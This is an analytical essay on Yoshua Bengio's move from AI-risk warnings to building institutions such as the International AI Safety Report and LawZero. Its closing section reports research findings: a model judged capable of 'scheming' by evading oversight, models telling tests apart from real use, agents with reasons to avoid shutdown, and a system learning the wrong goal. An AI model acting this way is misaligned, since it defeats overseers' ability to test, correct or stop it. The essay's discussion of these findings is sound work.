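# Yoshua Bengio's Move from Public Warnings to Building AI Safety Institutions, 2023 to 2026

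## Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety field and what would count as lasting change

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current artificial intelligence. In 2023 he began warning publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. He has since also taken leading positions in bodies that work on the problem. He chairs the International AI Safety Report (the Report), a scientific review that governments commissioned. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal, and co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a United Nations body of 40 experts. Informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether this institutional work changed the standing of AI safety more durably than media attention to his warnings did.

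### The scientist

A deep learning system learns a task from examples, whereas a conventional computer program follows steps that a programmer has spelled out. The system consists of many layers of simple computing units, which loosely resemble neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Researchers feed it examples, such as photographs labelled "cat", and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until they capture the patterns that link picture to label. By the early 2000s most of the field had lost interest in the idea. As Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'* recounts, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yann LeCun of New York University were part of the small group that kept working on it until powerful graphics processors and very large datasets made it the dominant approach. In March 2019 the three received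 the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

Much of Bengio's own work concerned language. In a 2000 paper, he represented the meaning of words as long lists of numbers that a network could learn from text. His group later introduced a form of "attention", a way for a network to weigh the parts of its input, which led to the transformer, the design used in today's chatbots. With his student Ian Goodfellow, he also developed generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates fake examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. In October 2025 he became the first living scientist to pass one million citations on Google Scholar, according to Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025).

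Bengio's citations show how many people build on deep learning, but they are not evidence that he is right about its dangers. His fellow laureates disagree about those dangers. Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) noted that Hinton shares his fear of existential risk, while LeCun disparages it. Bengio's citation record did get him a hearing, because nobody could dismiss him as an outsider who did not understand the technology.

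### AI safety before 2023

The field of AI safety studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The harms include deliberate misuse, accidents and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. The field grew out of writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on machines more capable than people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal field to the mid-2010s, when its main concern was alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

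It was small, and people argued about whether it should exist. Most mainstream AI researchers doubted its premise, which is why, according to *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), it began outside universities. Other critics, as *Studying People to Study AI* records, objected that its technical focus pushed aside AI's effects on society. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) it is still a "nascent research community" with workshops at the big AI conferences and no conference of its own. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, puts the whole field in 2022 at the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, some 300 of them technical. The figure rests on staff pages, LinkedIn and a good deal of guessing, and one commenter suspected that the author's counts run too low by 50 to 100%. Even a doubled figure would fall short of the headcount at Mila, the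 Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, which had about 1,000 students and researchers that year. (The comparison is rough, since it sets students against full-time posts.)

Scientific opinion was less hostile than those numbers suggest. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. *Survey of NLP Researchers* notes that respondents interpreted the question differently, so the figure is uncertain. Still, roughly a third of one large research community seems to have shared the worry before Bengio's public warnings in 2023, which limits how much credit he can be given for making it respectable among scientists.

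### Why he changed course

Bengio had never dismissed AI safety outright. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for research on AI's effects on society. A commenter on V_V's 2016 post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* described him as a sceptic who thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people thinking about the long term.

Bengio gave his fullest account of what happened next in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument but carried on as before. Human-level AI seemed to him decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He also assumed that the eventual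 machines would work quite differently from current ones, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for them.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, showed progress on deliberate reasoning, probably because of more computing power and more or better training rather than a new design principle. Bengio had worked for over two years on a method to give neural networks that ability, and he now thought the remaining gap might close soon. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

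Bengio adopted another argument from Hinton, that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would overtake people almost automatically. Digital machines calculate exactly and can share what they learn at enormous speed, whereas human speech carries about 39 bits a second. After reading more of the safety literature, Bengio concluded that nobody yet knew how to build a controllable AI agent, a system that pursues goals by taking actions. He also wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild. The BBC reported in a May 2023 headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. The phrase still circulates, but Bengio says he never used those words to any journalist.

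Three years later he was harder on himself. In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote that he minimised his colleagues' arguments and "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing whatever let him continue the work he loved. In the 2023 essay he had described this more gently as "looking the other way". The letter also presents ChatGPT's release as the moment that left him no choice, whereas in the essay his concern grows gradually through the winter and spring. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile from 2023, describes the same slow adjustment after a "visceral" first reaction. The essay is the better evidence for the order of events because he wrote it within months, while he wrote the letter to persuade employees of the leading AI companies to quit.

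The admission explains why Bengio held his old view but does not show that his new one is correct, and he wrote in 2023 that biases most likely still affected his thinking. He responded to that uncertainty with a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Before anyone had achieved a nuclear chain reaction, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down a 10% possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Bengio agreed with Fermi that scientists should not claim more than they can support, and with Szilard that decision-makers should act before they are certain, and he has since tried to fill both roles.

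### Timeline, March 2023 to November 2026

- March 2023: Bengio signs an open letter that asks AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023: He and Hinton head the signatories of a statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Garrison Lovely recounts in his newsletter.
- July 2023: He testifies before the US Senate.
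- August 2023: UN Secretary-General António Guterres appoints him to his Scientific Advisory Board.
- November 2023: At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces that Bengio will lead the Report.
- May 2024: An interim version of the Report comes out for the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: He becomes scientific director of Safeguarded AI, a British state-funded research programme on AI with quantitative safety guarantees.
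- January 2025: The first full Report appears.
- March 2025: He gives up the scientific directorships of Mila and of IVADO, a Montreal research consortium.
- June 2025: He launches LawZero.
- February 2026: The UN General Assembly appoints the UN Panel, with Bengio as a member; he later becomes co-chair with the journalist Maria Ressa.
- 11 September 2026: He publishes *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay on recent incidents.
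- 16 September 2026: He holds a press conference in Montreal with the Canadian and German ministers responsible for AI.
- September 2026: LawZero announces a funding commitment of up to C$300 million, with support from both governments.
- September 2026: He briefs the UN Security Council on the incidents.
- 8 October 2026: The newsletter *Transformer* publishes his letter to employees of AI companies.
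- 6 November 2026: He lectures in Berlin on the lack of independent oversight of AI companies.
- 24 November 2026: CBS News publishes an interview in which he warns of "huge dangers".

### Why there is no clean before and after

The list does not split into a period of public warnings followed by a period of building institutions, so one cannot compare the field's standing at the end of each and credit the difference to the institutions.

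Bengio was building institutions long before he became afraid of AI. Mila began in 1993 as his laboratory at the Université de Montréal and became a partnership of several Montreal universities and schools in 2017. IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025) credits him with a key role at IVADO since its creation. He had also worked on policy. According to his 2023 essay, a discussion he started with social scientists and humanists led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017–2018, and he led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, from 2020 to 2022. In 2023 he turned the skills and contacts he already had to AI safety.

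Bengio kept warning the public after he had institutions to run. On the day he stood beside the two ministers in Montreal (Van Dyk, 2026, *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»*), he also told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported. In Berlin that November, he called everyone "guinea pigs" in an experiment run by a dozen people, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* two and a half weeks later. The warnings probably help him raise money and find staff, and his official positions probably help the warnings get news coverage, so any estimate of their separate effects will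 be rough.

Mila is one precedent for an institution continuing after Bengio gave up its leadership. He left the scientific directorship on 28 March 2025 because, he said in Mila's announcement (2025), his work on AI safety was hard to reconcile with the administrative duties. Laurent Charlin filled in for five months, until Mila named Hugo Larochelle as the permanent successor (*Hugo Larochelle becomes the new Scientific Director of Mila*, 2025). The institute carried on, but it was more than thirty years old by then, Larochelle had trained under Bengio, and Bengio stayed on as scientific adviser. An institution only two or three years old might fare worse if he left.

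### Standing, and what would make a change durable

Standing means how seriously people take the AI safety field, judged by what they do as well as what they say. It can change separately among scientists, governments, funders and the public.

Scientific standing shows in what researchers believe about severe risks and, better, in what they publish and train students to work on. Governmental standing shows in laws, budgets and staffed agencies more than in speeches. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. That is a huge increase, but only in what leaders say, and it includes AI concerns of every kind. Financial standing shows in money and jobs, and money spent counts for more than a commitment of "up to" the same amount. Public standing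 shows in polls and votes. Press coverage may influence public opinion but does not measure it.

A change in any of these is durable if it persists after news coverage falls, after governments change and after the leading person steps down. All three tests are hard to run in late 2026. Incidents with AI agents have kept the subject in the news, so there has been little recent opportunity to see what lasts when coverage falls. Changes of government provide more evidence. Sunak, who announced the Report, lost office in July 2024, and Guterres leaves his post at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, 2026). Bengio still chairs the Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and is co-president of LawZero, so only his older institutions have had to manage without him as leader.

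A change could pass every test and still not be due to Bengio. Assessing his influence also requires judging what would probably have happened without him, and the rival answers differ on this. They are interpretations of the record more than the positions of organised camps, and a person could accept parts of several.

- The warnings did it: when a founder of deep learning said in 2023 that his own field might be dangerous, he made the concern respectable, and the institutions followed from that.
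- The scientific assessments did it: the Report, and later the UN Panel, gave governments a shared and regularly renewed account of the evidence, which headlines could not supply.
- The laboratory did it: LawZero turned a complaint about how companies build AI into a funded research programme with an alternative to offer.
- Other people and events did it: earlier researchers, funders, governments and the AI systems' own capabilities and failures would have raised the field's standing at about the same pace without him.

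## The case that the public warnings of 2023 did the lasting work

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, told Reuters that many people who worried about AI had kept quiet "for fear of being seen as paranoid Luddites", The Jerusalem Post reported in April 2023. The case for the warnings is that once a founder of deep learning had publicly shared the fear, officials could repeat it without embarrassment, and some of them went on to create the bodies that Bengio later led. If that is right, the institutions are among the effects of the warnings and shouldn't be treated as a rival explanation.

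Bengio made part of this argument himself. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an essay from June 2023, he wrote that media attention to existential risk was speeding up political discussion of AI regulation, citing recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak. He was not a neutral judge, so his claim is worth checking against what the people who issued the warnings asked for and how officials responded.

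### Two open letters

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research.

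The letter is dated 22 March, and Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The Future of Life Institute listed him first in its newsletter, ahead of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 technology figures signed early, and the number of signatories eventually passed 31,000.

The letter failed on its main demand, as no leading laboratory paused. But Tegmark told Reuters some weeks later that "a key goal" had been to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation. A pause already looked unlikely by then, so this was a convenient thing to say. Still, the long list of policy demands suggests that the organisers had wanted more than a pause from the start.

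The second appeal asked for much less. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and proposes no policy. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said they hoped to "open up discussion" because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

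The extinction statement's brevity allowed people to sign who would never have agreed on a moratorium. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) among the signatories. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not. The executives' signatures made the warning much harder to dismiss as the worry of outsiders, but they also make it harder to tell how much of its effect came from Bengio's standing.

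### The essays

Bengio set out his reasons in the same months. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay from May 2023, he defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. His argument rests on two premises. The first is that human-level machine intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. The second, which he shared with Hinton, is that a computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues them, and it might do enormous harm unless its goals strictly included human well-being. Bengio treated whether anyone would build such a system as a separate question.

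Bengio described several ways a dangerous AI might arise. A person who wanted to kill on a large scale could build one on purpose. A company or an army could give its AI more autonomy to beat rivals, and the AI could then adopt a harmful subgoal. In his example, an AI asked to fix climate change designs a virus because humans are the main obstacle. Competition could also favour more autonomous systems without anyone intending it.

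Bengio proposed, as a "good start", a ban on giving autonomy and agency to systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also argued that the safest AI would have no agency, and he later built LawZero on that idea. Some of the essay was of little use to a minister, such as his view that the risk should motivate people to end war and provide mental health care worldwide.

In the June FAQ he tried to break the disagreement into pieces. He asked experts for four probabilities:

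- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). A person who answers one half to every question gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. The formula treats B and C as independent, which they may well not be, and the result is no firmer than the guesses behind it. What it does do is show a sceptic which guess has to be very low for the total to be negligible. (Bengio's own numbers were loose as well. The FAQ applies his range of 5 to 20 years to superhuman AI, whereas his August essay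 applies it to human-level AI.)

### The Senate testimony

Bengio made his most detailed requests to lawmakers in Washington. On 25 July 2023 he testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, with Senator Richard Blumenthal presiding (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). The hearing was the second in a series that began in May, and the other witnesses were Russell and Amodei, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023).

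Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the senators that human-level AI was plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. A timeline under five years worried him most, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need longer than that to prepare. He said Hinton and LeCun had shortened their estimates too. That was a persuasive point, though LeCun does not share Bengio's fear of what would follow.

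Bengio named three dangers. People could use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or a computer virus. He noted that non-experts had already got GPT-4 to give advice on pandemic-grade pathogens. AI used in good faith could also cause harm by accident, as when a lending algorithm discriminates or a military system gives bad advice in a nuclear crisis. Finally, people could lose control of a system that concludes it must avoid being switched off in order to reach its goal. He compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract, because nobody can list every circumstance in advance and the other party can follow the wording while defeating the purpose.

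Governments could reduce these dangers, he argued, by acting on four factors: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match human intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. He made three main recommendations. The first was national and international regulation with mandatory standards, independent audits and criminal penalties for developing systems with dangerous capabilities. The second was a large increase in open research on AI safety and governance. The third was a network of secure laboratories, ideally nonprofit and independent of governments, that would work on defences against rogue AI under multilateral oversight. He then added a list of more specific measures, which fall roughly under his four factors:

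- Access: licences for the companies and people who handle highly capable systems, and no access to the most advanced models or their source code without one. A substantial fraction of the licensed organisations would have to spread the benefits.
- Goals: ethics boards in laboratories, documented safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards, and strict rules or bans on advanced systems that might develop goals of their own. He gave reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, as an example of a method that carries this risk.
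- Capability: registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and records of the size and scope of their training data.
- Action: labels on AI-generated content, automated screening for dangerous requests, limits on what AI can do online, social media and email accounts tied to a person who has shown identification, and closer monitoring of biotechnology companies.

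Finally he asked for a worldwide treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Governments most readily adopted the measures that require companies to disclose information. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they train and test them, publish a summary of the training data and notify the European Commission when a model passes a threshold of computing power. For the most powerful models, they must also assess severe risks. The EU and China both have labelling rules for AI-generated content. In October 2023 US President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Bengio had recommended to the senators as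 an example of flexible law, lapsed the same month.

His call for research money also had some success, including Canadian and German support for LawZero, although one nonprofit laboratory is far from the international network he described. The more restrictive proposals made little progress. There is no worldwide AI safety treaty and no UN agency that inspects AI laboratories. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and sell systems designed to act online.

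The timing is also a reason not to give his testimony much credit for the measures that did pass. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. In April 2023, three months before the hearing, China's regulator published draft rules that would require companies to submit security assessments before launching generative AI services, according to The Jerusalem Post. Any lasting effect of the warnings is more likely to be found in Britain.

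### From the letters to Bletchley

The pause letter had a documented effect in Brussels. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the AI Act published their own letter. They disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements" in the pause letter but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and called on Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit. They also wrote that the arrival of powerful AI had prompted them to reflect, so the pause letter was at most one cause among others.

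The only link between that call and the British summit is that the summit came later. The government did not mention the European lawmakers when it announced the summit on 7 June, and the lawmakers had wanted von der Leyen and Biden to convene one. Britain had already set out a plan for AI regulation in March and announced a taskforce on foundation models in April, according to Silicon UK's *UK To Host First Global Safety Summit For AI*.

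The evidence is stronger for the extinction statement. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), UK officials noted that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" of a danger comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons. The announcement came only eight days after the statement, which makes it harder to argue that the statement led to the summit, because governments seldom conceive and announce a world summit in a week. Officials also cited G7 talks in Hiroshima and a May meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, both of which preceded the statement. The announcement shows that officials used the statement to justify the summit, but only dated internal papers could show whether it helped them decide to hold one.

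Other leaders used the statement in the same way. The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported in its June newsletter that the UN Secretary-General had said "we must take these warnings seriously". At the G20 summit in September, von der Leyen (2023) called it "telling" that even AI's makers wanted regulation (*Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). Days later, she recalled the extinction warning when she proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to ANSA (2023).

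Sunak went furthest, quoting the whole statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) on 26 October, a week before the summit. He said that when so many of the technology's biggest developers gave such warnings, leaders had a responsibility to act, "and that is what I am doing today". He then announced an AI Safety Institute and proposed an international expert panel to write a "State of AI Science" report, the origin of the Report that Bengio chairs. This is about as direct as public evidence of influence gets, because a head of government gave the warning as a reason for founding institutions.

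Two details weaken the case that Bengio's own warnings did the lasting work. Sunak cited the developers of AI, which describes Altman, Hassabis and Amodei better than a university professor. He also declined to "rush to regulate", so he shared the signatories' alarm but did not adopt the binding rules that Bengio had requested in Washington. Bengio's public warnings preceded his appointment at Bletchley in November, but his scientific record and earlier policy work would have qualified him without them.

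### The objection about present harms

Some critics thought the warnings did damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The pause letter's first footnote cites a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, and within days the paper's listed authors objected that the letter ignored present-day exploitation and discrimination. Urs Gasser, a specialist in technology governance, discussed the questions the letter deflected attention from and argued for an AI inspection agency in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023). Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, made a different criticism in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), where he responded to the speech with a reminder that extrapolation is "a very inexact process".

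The signatories answered that governments could deal with both current harms and the risk of extinction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the industry and governments should address the risk to human existence while they dealt with misinformation and malicious use. Bengio asked whether anyone would ignore future sea-level rise because climate change was already causing droughts. He added that audits, oversight and tests for harm help with both problems, and that attention to extinction was helping the campaign against current harms more than any earlier effort had.

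The British record partly supports both sides. Sunak included bias and misinformation in the new institute's work, as Bengio would have predicted. But in February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it on threats such as weapons and cyber-attacks. The methods do overlap, as Bengio said, but that did not guarantee present harms equal attention.

### The issue-attention cycle

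A more general objection is that public alarm fades. In the classic account, *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it. A dramatic event then alarms people, who expect a quick solution. They gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. After that, the problem gets only occasional bursts of interest.

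AI risk partly fits this account. Downs thought the cycle was most likely when only a minority suffers from a problem and its cause benefits a majority or a powerful few. Catastrophic AI risk has no victims yet, and the technology has many users and very rich owners. Downs also expected interest to fade once a problem had nothing exciting about it, but new systems and incidents keep returning AI to the news.

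Downs's own essay contains the best reply to the objection. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), that institutions created while interest is high "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. On this view, a warning need not hold attention for long if governments build institutions in the meantime. Baumgartner and Jones likewise described American policy, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, as long periods of stability broken by dramatic change, when governments create new programmes and end old ones.

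Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Organisational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In five policy areas, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. However, their last "decade" runs for more than twelve years, which inflates the later totals, and their own table shows that housing, which peaked in the 1940s, was no busier afterwards. They also counted closures and replacements as activity, so a busy policy area does not prove that any particular agency survived. Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty, as a body that still existed, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and the successor closed in 1981. Head Start, a preschool programme the Office had launched, lasted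 far longer.

The measures governments took in the autumn of 2023 have a similarly mixed history. Britain's institute survived the end of Sunak's government, with a new name and a narrower focus, but Biden's reporting order ended with his presidency. The institute tests models and advises ministers, while the order put duties on companies. Downs would have expected the order to meet more resistance because it burdened a powerful group. Sunak's refusal to regulate, which disappointed people who wanted binding rules, may have helped his institute last.

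## The case that the International AI Safety Report changed the field's standing

Sunak proposed his safety institute and his expert report in the same speech, and the institute has supplied staff for the Report from the beginning. The extinction statement had given ministers one sentence and a list of signatures. Officials who took it seriously could not tell from it which dangers had evidence behind them, how good the evidence was or who disputed it. The case for the Report is that it answered those questions in a form governments could use without siding with Bengio, and that it can do so again each year regardless of press interest.

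### How the Report comes together

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to develop "an international, independent, and inclusive report" on the most advanced AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Britain, as host, chose the chair alone when it commissioned Bengio to deliver the report.

The rules followed in February 2024. In the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), officials gave the Chair the final decision on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the wording. Those rules formally covered only the first report, in its interim and full versions, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second. Put together, the steps are these:

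1. The Chair sets the scope. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members countries and international organisations nominate, advises him.
2. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The 2026 writing team had more than 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers.
3. The writers draft from published research, and outside specialists comment on the early drafts.
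4. A consolidated draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
5. The secretariat collates the Panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The writers and the Chair take up the comments they think appropriate.
6. The Panel sees a near-final version. The Chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus, and where they fail the Chair decides. A member who still disagrees can have the dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix.

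The Panel can therefore advise but cannot veto. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the process typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Oxford University. Bengio's team can publish every year because no government has to agree to the text. Every edition carries a disclaimer that no government has done so.

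Britain has closer ties to the report than any other country. Its AI institute runs the secretariat with a small team at Mila, and the Crown owns the copyright. The UK government maintains that neither governments nor companies influenced the content. It promised to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and it was still providing the secretariat in February 2026.

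The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies. It describes what governments and companies could do and how well each measure works, and leaves the choice to others. Readers don't always notice this, as when the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which covers UN negotiations, headed its summary of the 2026 edition *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The interim report also strayed a little from neutrality at its end, where it invoked the precautionary principle and spoke of "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks. The Report has been neutral about particular laws, but it has hardly been neutral about whether AI safety deserves money and attention.

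### Five publications in 21 months

The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May with 75 contributors. It covered only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of tasks. It grouped the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use rather than from any one system. Later editions kept these categories.

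The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed on 29 January 2025 with 96 contributors. It described scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations as established harms that nobody could fully remedy. It described evidence of AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as "gradually emerging". The text was out of date before publication because OpenAI released test results for a model called o3 soon after the writing ended on 5 December 2024. Bengio added a note admitting that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test he had until recently thought out of reach.

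Two shorter "Key Updates" addressed that problem. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that developers were now getting much of their progress by training models to reason step by step. Within a year, the software tasks that leading systems could complete half the time had grown from ones that take a person 18 minutes to ones that take over two hours. The second update, on safeguards, appeared on 25 November (Australian Government, *Second key update*, 2025). In the foreword, Bengio (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) wrote that developers had better techniques for training safer models and monitoring them, but that it was often uncertain how well these prevented harm.

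The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, with over 100 contributors. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the British security think tank BISI. Bengio and colleagues found that testing models before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, most without a legal obligation to do so. The edition also added forecasts and a set of scenarios for 2030 from the OECD.

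### Whether the United States backed the 2026 edition

The United States did not back the February 2026 report, at least not in the way that 29 other countries did. Saif Khan, a US Commerce Department official, had sat on the Expert Advisory Panel for the interim report and the first full edition. Six months into President Trump's second term, the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. The October 2025 update still referred to 30 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) put the number at 29, and the missing country was the United States. TIME reported this on publication day under the headline "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report".

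The Chair's own publicity made the number of countries easy to misread. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release from the Office of the Chair, refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". This is accurate, since 29 countries plus the UN, the OECD and the EU make 32, but BISI took it to mean more than 30 countries "alongside" the EU and the others. The office reissued the release on 5 February with a note saying it had added a link and another quotation, but it left the phrase about 30 countries unchanged.

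The absence of a US nomination matters somewhat less because a nomination was never an endorsement and Americans still did much of the writing. OpenAI, which was not among the company reviewers in 2025, joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft in reviewing the 2026 edition. But if a durable change is one that outlasts a change of government, the Report achieved that in Britain, where Labour ministers took over a Conservative project and kept writing its forewords, but not in the United States, which produced more than half of the notable general-purpose models of 2023.

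### Loss of control, from theorem to experiment

Loss of control is a good test of whether the Report improved on the warnings, because fear of it prompted many of them and scientists disagreed sharply about it.

In May 2024, the interim International AI Safety Report called the plausibility of humans losing control of AI "highly contentious". It reported broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of this, but three opinions about future systems: that loss of control was implausible, that it was likely, and that it was unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. Much of the evidence was mathematical. In some models of idealised agents, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal. The report explained that this might not apply to real systems, because most of these models assume a goal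 picked at random, whereas developers have a lot of influence over their systems' goals.

The International AI Safety Report also notes that the extinction statement does not explicitly mention loss of control, and that scientists' opinions "cannot replace this research". It is a point in favour of the process that Bengio, the statement's second signatory after Hinton, was a year later chairing a document that treated the signatures as weak evidence.

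The January 2025 International AI Safety Report distinguished passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to systems too fast or opaque to supervise, from active loss of control, in which systems behave in ways that defeat supervision. The active kind would require systems that had the right capabilities and some reason to use them against people. Bengio and his fellow writers listed ten such capabilities, including deception, persuasion and self-replication. The new evidence included an evaluation that OpenAI had commissioned of its o1 model. The evaluators judged it capable of simple "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal by evading human oversight.

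The International AI Safety Report used a video game experiment to explain how an AI system might acquire the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot, because going there had earned the reward just as reliably as getting the coin. The report added that there was little evidence that this was a major cause of problems in general-purpose AI.

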